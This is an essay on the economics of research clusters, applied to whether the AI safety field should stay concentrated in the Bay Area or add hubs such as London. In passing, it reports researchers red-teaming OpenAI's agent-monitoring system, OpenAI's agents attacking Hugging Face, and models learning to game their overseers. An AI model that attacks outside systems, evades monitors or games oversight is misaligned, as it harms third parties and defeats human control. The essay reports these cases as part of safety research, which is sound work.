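Real sites differ in quality, which weakens the argument considerably. Suppose two cities have 200 researchers each, but one offers everybody 10 points more because the frontier labs are there. At 200 researchers, one more arrival barely lowers the benefit to the others, while a person who moves to the better city gains 10 points. The combined total is highest when the better city has about 212 researchers and the worse one about 188. If residents of the better city could limit its size, they would cap it at 200.

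Albouy and colleagues applied a model of this kind to the United States and found that large cities may be about a third too small, though this reduces consumption by only around 1% when people can move freely. The journal version, *The optimal distribution of population across cities* (2019), adds that smaller cities on poorer sites are too big. *Cities in the Developing World* takes the older view that cities tend to be too large and too few, though it says economists can't measure the individual causes well enough to design detailed policies. The two views are compatible, because Albouy and colleagues also expect overcrowding to be more common in developing countries.

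Their other reason is that moving to a large city can benefit people who live elsewhere. Someone who earns more there pays more federal tax, which helps the whole country, but has no reason to consider this when choosing where to live. Research also benefits people elsewhere, because a published result is useful everywhere. A researcher who would do better work in Berkeley but dislikes the rent may stay away, even though the field would gain more from her move than she would lose. Individual decisions can therefore leave a hub too small as well as too large.

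Housing rules may also keep people out of productive cities. In *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, Hsieh and Moretti (2019) estimated that limits on new housing in places like New York and the Bay Area lowered American growth by 36% between 1964 and 2009. Greaney (2026) disputes their estimate in a comment on the paper, reporting errors in their code and finding that the results depend on the unit in which they count population. Hsieh and Moretti had found that looser rules in three cities would raise GDP by 3.7%, but the gain is about a hundred times smaller in Greaney's modified version of the model.

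According to an update to Salim Furth's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?*, Hsieh has replied that Greaney overlooks effects on the wider economy that make the choice of unit harmless. Furth points out that this doesn't address the alleged coding errors. Neither estimate is a reliable measure of how much research the Bay Area's rents prevent. Furth also doubts that the next millions of people to move there would be as keen on technology or risk as those who already have. Similarly, the next 500 safety researchers may gain less from Berkeley than those who have already chosen it.

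### What it would cost to split the field

A simple model shows how many new people a second hub has to attract to be worthwhile. Suppose a hub of n researchers produces n^(1+e), where e is the cluster-size elasticity. If the same researchers divide equally between two hubs, they produce

2 × (n/2)^(1+e) = n^(1+e)/2^e.

With Moretti's original elasticity of 0.0676, 2^e is about 1.048, so the split lowers output by about 4.6%. To make up the loss, the two hubs need 2^(e/(1+e)) times as many researchers in total, or about 4.5% more. A field of 1,000 researchers would make up the loss if the second hub brought in 45 people who would not otherwise have joined the field.

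| Elasticity | Where the figure comes from | Output lost by an equal split | Extra researchers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No cluster effect | 0% | None |
| 0.0588 | Wiebe's corrected average | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.0676 | Moretti's original average | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| 0.143 | Wiebe, largest quarter of clusters | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| 0.3 | A high value, near the range for Rochester | 18.8% | 17.3% |

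If the elasticity is zero, any researcher the second hub adds is a gain. All the positive figures in the table depend on larger clusters causing higher output, and the corrected evidence on inventors does not establish that they do.

A smaller second hub reduces the field's output by less, but it needs more newcomers relative to its size to offset the loss. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 researchers leave to start one. With an elasticity of 0.0676, the field loses about 2.1% of its output, and the new hub has to attract about 23 newcomers, or 23% of its initial size, to make up for it. A second hub that starts with 500 researchers needs 45, or 9%.

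Lower costs can justify a second hub even if it attracts no newcomers. Suppose a funder splits a fixed budget equally between two hubs. At an elasticity of 0.0676, the split breaks even if researchers in the second hub cost about 8% less than those in the first, because the savings pay for more people. At 0.3, they would have to cost about 25% less. Homes in a place like Bellingham are much more than 25% cheaper than in Berkeley, but housing is only part of what a researcher costs.

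### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out congestion, and each additional researcher adds slightly more than the last, so a hub can never become too big. This favours a single hub, as does the assumption that nothing useful passes between hubs. In practice, researchers read one another's papers and visit one another's offices. Different hubs might also try different ideas, though London and the Bay Area don't clearly do so.

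Other omissions make the model too favourable to a second hub. It treats all researchers as equally productive, but if newcomers are half as productive as existing researchers, the second hub needs roughly twice as many of them. Somebody also has to find a building, raise money and run the hub, and that person might otherwise have done research. The model also ignores the benefits of being near organisations outside the field. A hub in the Bay Area is close to Anthropic and OpenAI whatever its size, while one in Denver is not.

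Finally, the model uses the same elasticity for hubs of every size. If the elasticity is higher in large clusters, as in Wiebe's corrected figures, breaking one up reduces productivity more than the model predicts.

Moretti estimated the national benefit of clusters by imagining that American inventors were moved until every city had the same number in each research field. Computer scientists in the Bay Area would produce about 23% fewer patents each, and those in Memphis about 23% more. The national total would fall because the Bay Area has far more computer scientists. Across all fields, he estimated that the number of patents would fall by about 11%.

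Wiebe repeated the exercise of spreading inventors evenly over 179 cities, with corrections, and found a loss of about 9% with a single elasticity. When he let the elasticity vary with cluster size, the loss rose to 24% or 35%, depending on how he ranked the clusters. Weighting patents by citations lowered it to between 12% and 24%. He warns that none of these losses would be real if the elasticity isn't causal. Adding one hub would also be a far less drastic change than spreading inventors evenly.

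It is unclear whether the Bay Area's AI safety cluster counts as large. It is the largest in its field, which suggests using the higher elasticities. But in 2007 Microsoft alone had 1,389 computer science inventors in Seattle, more than McAleese's count of everyone in AI safety worldwide. If the benefit depends on the number of people rather than on rank, even the largest AI safety hub is a fairly small cluster.

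Wiebe's results for less prolific inventors do not fit congestion well. For the bottom 90%, he finds that the negative relationship between cluster size and output is strongest in the smallest quarter of clusters, where the elasticity is −0.068. If crowding were the cause, the harm should be greatest in the largest clusters. Perhaps small clusters have only a few good jobs, so one strong newcomer can take a job that someone else would have had. Whatever the reason, moving to a smaller hub does not guarantee an escape from competition.

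### Proposals for more hubs

*There should be more AI safety hubs* uses "hub" to mean a co-working space set up to help the field grow locally, which is smaller than a city full of employers. The post lists Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal as places with many technology workers but no such space.

The main argument for a second hub is that mid-career professionals often can't move, and potential founders have the same problem. Someone with a good idea for an organization may lack colleagues who take it seriously. A local office could provide those colleagues and help set up the organization. If the organization succeeds, it creates jobs for other people who can't leave the city. The office would also let people considering a career change meet researchers before they give up a salary.

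In the splitting model, these people are a clear gain because the Bay Area loses nobody when they join. But a new hub also attracts people who would otherwise have moved to Berkeley. Suppose the Bay Area has 600 researchers and a Denver office has 30. With an elasticity of 0.0676, the field gains if more than about seven of the 30 would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. An office of people who can't move should easily meet that threshold, but one that recruits recent graduates nationwide might not.

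The same post lists four objections. Setting up a hub takes a lot of time from people who could be doing other valuable work. It is also expensive, although the author thinks the field generally has enough money. A field can't easily grow in a city without a hub, but it is hard to justify an office before anyone is there to use it. Finally, the benefits of concentration may be so large that drawing people away from the Bay Area, Washington or London does more harm than good, even if it helps those who can't move.

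The post gives no figures for any of these, so readers can't tell which matters most. At the elasticities in the table, the loss from reduced concentration is modest, and the loss of research time to running the office could easily be larger. If three experienced researchers in a hub of 30 stop doing research to manage it, the hub loses a tenth of its research staff.

The shortage of people at the start is a milder form of the empty third city's problem. A founder doesn't have to persuade a hundred people to move if some already live nearby. A university group and remote employees of organizations in other cities could use the office from the first day. A commenter on the post asks whether hubs should come before or after the people, and suggests that Boston is long overdue for one while Seattle should wait for more momentum. Waiting helps a funder because a dozen regular users are better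 evidence of demand than a map of technology workers.

A busy co-working space in a small city would offer daily contact with colleagues, but fewer employers to choose from than a large cluster.

### London

London is the best available test of whether a second hub adds researchers. Its main organizations started at different times and for different reasons.

| Organization | Started | Technical safety staff in 2025, on McAleese's count |
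|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 30 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | 50 |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | 19 |
| London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) | 2023 | A shared office that houses other organizations |

DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis has said in interviews that an early investor wanted the company in Silicon Valley, but he preferred London because Britain had plenty of good scientists and few companies competing to hire them. If he was right, DeepMind hired at least some people who would not have gone to California. Most of them, though, were researchers in AI generally, and safety staff are a small part of the company.

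The government institute began as a taskforce that Britain set up in 2023 with £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in 2025. Apollo and LISA also started in 2023. So 69 of the 99 people McAleese counted at London's three largest technical employers worked for organizations that hadn't existed three years earlier.

The institute may have grown rapidly by hiring people who already worked in the field. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, and the research director who wrote *Reflections on AISI* was returning to the Bay Area. In 2024 the institute also announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there, which suggests that London alone could not supply everyone it wanted. But these examples are weak evidence of where the rest of the staff came from, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown.

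The splitting model can be used to estimate how many of London's researchers would have to be new to the field for a second hub to be worthwhile. The ten largest technical organizations have 158 people based in the Bay Area and 99 in London. At an elasticity of 0.0676, the present arrangement does better than a single Bay Area hub if more than about 11 of the 99 would not otherwise have been in the field. At an elasticity of 0.3, the threshold is about 36.

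How many people a second hub adds to the field depends on whether jobs or good applicants are in short supply. Suppose a researcher leaves a Berkeley nonprofit for the government institute in London. If there are more good applicants than jobs, the nonprofit hires somebody else and the field gains a researcher. If good applicants are scarce, the Berkeley post stays empty and the field doesn't grow. The limit probably differs by seniority, because many juniors compete for each place on a training programme, while experienced research leads are hard to find.

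Much of London's money was new to the field, since the British government would not have spent £100 million on researchers in Berkeley. Its institute therefore pays for jobs that would not otherwise exist. London is also open to people who can't work in the United States, which caps new skilled-worker visas for most companies and allocates them by lottery. Britain has no annual limit on its main equivalent. Some European researchers would surely have stayed out of the field, or worked in it less, if every job had been in California.

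London therefore probably passes the easier test of 11 people in 99. It is less certain to pass the harder test of 36, though that seems possible given that one public employer created 50 posts. Better evidence would be easy to collect. Public career profiles would show where each person worked before, but someone would have to ask them what they would have done if the London job hadn't existed and which other offers they had turned down, preferably soon after they were hired.

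Even a clear success in London would not mean that Denver or Atlanta could support a hub. London had a major AI company, several strong universities and a national government before LISA opened. London's example shows that a second hub can grow in a capital city with large employers who have their own reasons to be there. The proposals for co-working spaces mostly concern cities without such employers.

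### Clusters that somebody planned

Governments have often tried to create clusters on purpose. One of the better-known successes is Research Triangle Park in North Carolina, which opened in 1959 between three universities. It attracted few large tenants until IBM decided to build there in 1965. The area took decades to become the centre of pharmaceutical research it is now, so a funder whose grants last three years would probably have given up.

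Japan took a more forceful approach in the 1970s, when it moved dozens of national research institutes to the new town of Tsukuba, outside Tokyo. A government can populate an empty city by ordering its own employees to move there. But most of these institutes already existed, so at first the move mainly changed where Japanese science took place.

American states more often pay companies to come. Nevada offered Tesla $1.3 billion for its factory near Reno, and Wisconsin offered the electronics maker Foxconn $3 billion, according to Moretti. Foxconn had promised up to 13,000 jobs, but in 2021 it cut the plan to fewer than 1,500, and the state reduced the subsidy to match. These deals were for factories rather than laboratories, but they are a useful reminder that studies of famous clusters leave out most of the places that tried to become one.

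Moretti's elasticity gives a rough estimate of how much one large employer raises the productivity of other researchers nearby. He estimates that Microsoft's presence in 2007 made other computer scientists in Seattle about 8% more productive, while Cisco's added only 0.2% in the Bay Area, where it was one of many employers. The same calculation for AI safety, using only the ten largest technical organizations, suggests that the UK AI Security Institute raises the output of other London researchers by about 5%, and Anthropic that of others in the Bay Area by about 2%. Even if the elasticity is causal, this calculation ignores the possibility that a secretive employer helps nearby researchers less than an open one does.

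The best evidence that a planned facility can create a research cluster comes from the Diamond Light Source, a synchrotron in Oxfordshire. This type of particle accelerator produces very bright X-rays for studying materials and proteins. Helmers and Overman (2017) compared the area around it with the runner-up site near Manchester, which was a much fairer comparison site than an ordinary county. They found that related research gathered near the synchrotron. Moretti summarizes the result as a rise in research output within 25 kilometres.

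Some of this research might otherwise have happened near Manchester. The runner-up site there had Britain's previous synchrotron, which closed in 2008, soon after Diamond opened. If so, comparing the two places would add the north-west's loss to Oxfordshire's gain and overstate the national gain.

Diamond also gave scientists who need its X-rays a strong reason to work near the machine. Few AI safety hubs have a similar draw, because safety researchers can rent computing power from anywhere. The closest equivalent is access to something that its owner won't send over the internet, such as an unreleased model or classified information about threats. Unlike a co-working space, a government institute or a frontier lab can offer that kind of access.

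## Whether findings about inventors and firms apply to AI safety

Studies of clusters hardly mention access to closed laboratories, because they mostly follow inventors who file patents and companies that sell products. AI safety researchers seldom patent anything, and many work for nonprofits that give their results away. Some of these differences make living near other researchers less useful than the studies imply, and others make it more useful.

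### Counting papers and citations

Moretti could measure inventors' output by counting patents, because the patent office records them. Safety research has no agreed measure of output, and the obvious substitutes can be very misleading.

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025, while the technical staff of specialist organizations only doubled, by McAleese's estimates. Most of the growth in papers came from people outside those organizations who took up the subject, so dividing papers by specialist staff would give a misleading, nearly eightfold rise in output per head. A study of clusters in these years could easily mistake the subject's growing popularity for an effect of location.

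The result also depends on who gets credit for a paper. Google DeepMind had some part in 107 of the 2,328 safety papers accepted since 2019, but led only 42. It ranks first when every organization involved is counted, which favours London. If only the lead organization counts, MATS ranks first with 48 papers, which favours Berkeley. But the lead count credits a training programme even if the authors only thank it in their acknowledgements, while a company gets credit only if its own staff led the work.

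Citations partly measure how many people know the author. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and each has a 5% chance of citing a given paper if its author works in the same city and a 1% chance otherwise. The paper will get about 22 citations if the author works in a hub of 300, and about 11 if she works in a hub of 20. Moving from the small hub to the large one would double her citations even if her work were no better.

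Counts of papers and citations would largely miss some very useful work. According to METR, the Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses, which OpenAI can now fix, but this work would not add to a count of conference papers. Corrections also get little credit. Moretti's article will probably always have more citations than the comment that corrected it.

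Citations would therefore tend to make large hubs look more productive than they are. Leaving out confidential work would understate the Bay Area's output, because several frontier labs there do work they never publish.

### What a better test would record

Scores on safety benchmarks can mislead, though they may seem more objective than citations. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many of these benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a researcher who raises a score may only have made the model more capable. Good results may also not carry over to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure such tests reveal much beyond the settings in which researchers ran them.

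A better test would follow the same researchers before and after a move and record, for each project:

- whether another team could reproduce the result;
- whether the method still worked on models it was not designed for;
- whether a developer changed a model, a safeguard or a release decision because of it;
- how experts rated the work without knowing who did it or where.

The developer's response comes closest of these to what people want from safety research, but it favours researchers whom the labs already know. The test should also include abandoned projects, since nearby researchers are supposed to help one another drop bad ideas sooner.

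Even with a perfect measure, the field may be too small to detect an effect of the size Moretti reported. Suppose output varies between researchers with a standard deviation of 0.5 in logs, so it is common for someone to produce 65% more than the typical researcher. If funders assigned people at random to two hubs, one twice as large as the other, they would need about 1,800 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting an elasticity of 0.0676. That is more than three times as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field. If one hub were ten times as large as the other, about 160 people in each would be enough. A test should therefore compare places of very different sizes. A comparison of London with the Bay Area would probably not detect the effect even if it were real.

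### Published research and closed laboratories

Much safety research is more open than the work of the technology companies that economists have studied. Nonprofits publish papers with code, and some companies let anyone download their models. For this kind of work, the studies probably overstate the value of being nearby.

Other safety research needs things that frontier labs do not share. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. To find out whether a training run taught a model to deceive, a researcher may need unreleased versions of the model, the training data and a conversation with the people who ran the training.

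Labs can provide some of this remotely, such as the secure access OpenAI gave outside teams to early versions of GPT-5. But in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes such evaluators as able to watch models develop during training and speak directly to employees.

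Anthropic has since done much of what it promised. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access so far.

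OpenAI has offered less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay from early December, using OpenAI's devices in its offices, and says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

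The assessors also have limited contact with OpenAI's staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any unapproved employee who contacts them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another safety research group, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they do not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access, a judgment that Transluce's description of its terms supports.

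These arrangements give some evaluators a strong reason to work in San Francisco, but the two teams of six equal only about 2% of the 600 technical researchers in McAleese's estimate. Some visits are also short. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the outside researchers who investigated spent six days at OpenAI. A team from London could fly in for six days, and could rent a flat for a four-month assignment.

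Apollo, which is based in London, already had three people in a San Francisco office by May and aimed to have more than ten there by the end of the year. It was hiring for its scheming and monitoring teams in both cities. Apollo may have wanted to be near the labs, but Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives no reason for the location, and the office opened before either company made its promise.

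What the evaluators learn may not spread far. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from the evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Knowledge shared with six named people under a contract is not a spillover, and researchers working nearby may learn nothing until the report comes out.

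Informal conversations may have become riskier too. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell friends at other organizations less. Confidentiality therefore reduces the benefit of working near a lab, even as access makes working inside one more valuable.

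### When safety research makes AI more capable

Economists usually count a knowledge spillover as a benefit, but one company's research can also hurt another by taking away its customers. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates the two effects. IBM and Intel did similar research but mostly sold different things, so IBM could learn from Intel without losing many customers to it. IBM and Apple both sold personal computers, so a better Apple computer could cost IBM sales.

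For each American company i in their data, they added up the research of every other company j in two ways:

technology pool = Σ Tᵢⱼ × Rⱼ

rivals' pool = Σ Pᵢⱼ × Rⱼ

Here R is a company's accumulated research spending, T is how similar two companies' patents are, and P is how similar their product markets are. Companies with a larger technology pool had more patents, higher productivity and a higher market value. A larger rivals' pool lowered a company's market value. The researchers used changes in tax breaks for research to separate cause from correlation. They found that the benefit from the technology pool was larger than the harm from the rivals' pool, and estimated that extra research returned about 55% to society but only about 21% to the company that paid for it.

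The harm in their study comes from lost sales, but in AI safety the knowledge itself might do harm if it helps companies build more capable systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. The study's method would count the spread of that knowledge as a helpful spillover, because the company that gained it became more productive.

Knowledge does flow in this direction. Researchers at OpenAI, some of them motivated by safety, developed ways to train language models on human feedback. In 2022 they reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. ChatGPT used the same approach. Interpretability research has had similar effects on a smaller scale. After researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a model that continue repeated patterns, a team at Stanford used tasks based on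 them to help design a new kind of language model.

People who think this flow is harmful argue that more useful models bring in customers and investment, which speed up the next generation and leave less time for safety research. People who think it is mostly harmless reply that the labs' many capable engineers would soon have found the same methods. They can also point out that a safety method protects nobody until a lab adopts it, so blocking the flow would defeat the purpose of the research. More capable models can also make safety questions easier to study. Apollo Research says its questions about models that learn to game their overseers are far more tractable than a year earlier, because examples now occur naturally.

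The two sides disagree mainly about how much time a safety idea saves compared with how much it takes away by speeding up dangerous systems. Suppose the field has 1,000 researchers and needs to do 5,000 researcher-years of work before the first dangerous system arrives, so the work takes five years. If contact with the labs makes safety researchers 5% more productive, they finish almost three months sooner. The field is still better off by about a month if the same contact brings the dangerous system forward by two months, but it is worse off if the system comes four months sooner. Nobody has measured how much contact with the labs raises safety researchers' productivity or how far it brings the dangerous system forward.

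Safety and capabilities research are not always distinct enough to tell which ideas are risky. Mother Jones reports that Goodfire will use its interpretability tools at OpenAI to monitor training runs, correct unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. A tool that explains why a training run went wrong could help its users build a safer model or just a more capable one.

If the flow of ideas from safety researchers to capabilities staff is harmful, the gain from working close to a lab is smaller than it looks. But moving safety researchers to Denver would do little to stop that flow, because the labs could still read their papers. Distance would limit only the spread of unpublished ideas, and much of the contact between safety and capabilities staff happens inside the labs. The possible harm is therefore a better reason to be careful about what to publish than to choose a different city.

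### If AI systems do more of the research

Nearly all the evidence on clusters concerns research that people did themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the shortage of human researchers as the reason for automating some alignment research. They built AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and learn from the results, and report that the agents did better than human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

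In a larger study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them, and tried to improve several safety scores without making the model less capable. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic, which supported the work through its fellowship programme, says the agents closed 85% of the "deception safety gap", compared with 20% for human researchers.

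Giving the agents human ideas to start with did not improve their results. This suggests that an agent may need little guidance from experienced researchers, the people a newcomer moves to Berkeley to meet. But all ten problems had public benchmarks, so somebody had decided what counted as success before the agents began. The study's narrower title therefore fits the evidence better than the one on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

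In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and the figure covers AI research in general, not just safety research. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Like the August study, the figure is the company's own evidence about its own product. An earlier outside review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its claims about automated research, partly because a survey of how people used the model had too small a sample and badly framed questions.

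If automation does spread, its effect on clusters depends on which part of the work nearby researchers speed up. Suppose a project takes ten months, two to choose a good question and eight to run the experiments. If talking to a neighbour saves one month of choosing, the project takes 10% less time. If agents then cut the experiments to half a month, the project takes two and a half months without the conversation and one and a half with it, a saving of 40%. But if neighbours mainly help with debugging, agents could take over most of that help.

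Both could happen to the researcher in Warsaw. An agent could test her probe overnight on hundreds of rewritten sentences and find the problem with "not", but it could not tell her that the Berkeley team no longer trusted probes.

Access to models and computing power would probably matter more. Frontier labs can use their newest models before releasing them, so their safety researchers could have better agents than anyone outside. That would make working at a lab, or having a contract with one, more valuable without necessarily helping other researchers in the same city. A funder could respond by paying for computing power in Warsaw instead of rent in Berkeley. But neither study of automated researchers looked at location, so any claim that automation will weaken or strengthen the Bay Area's advantage is still an untested inference.
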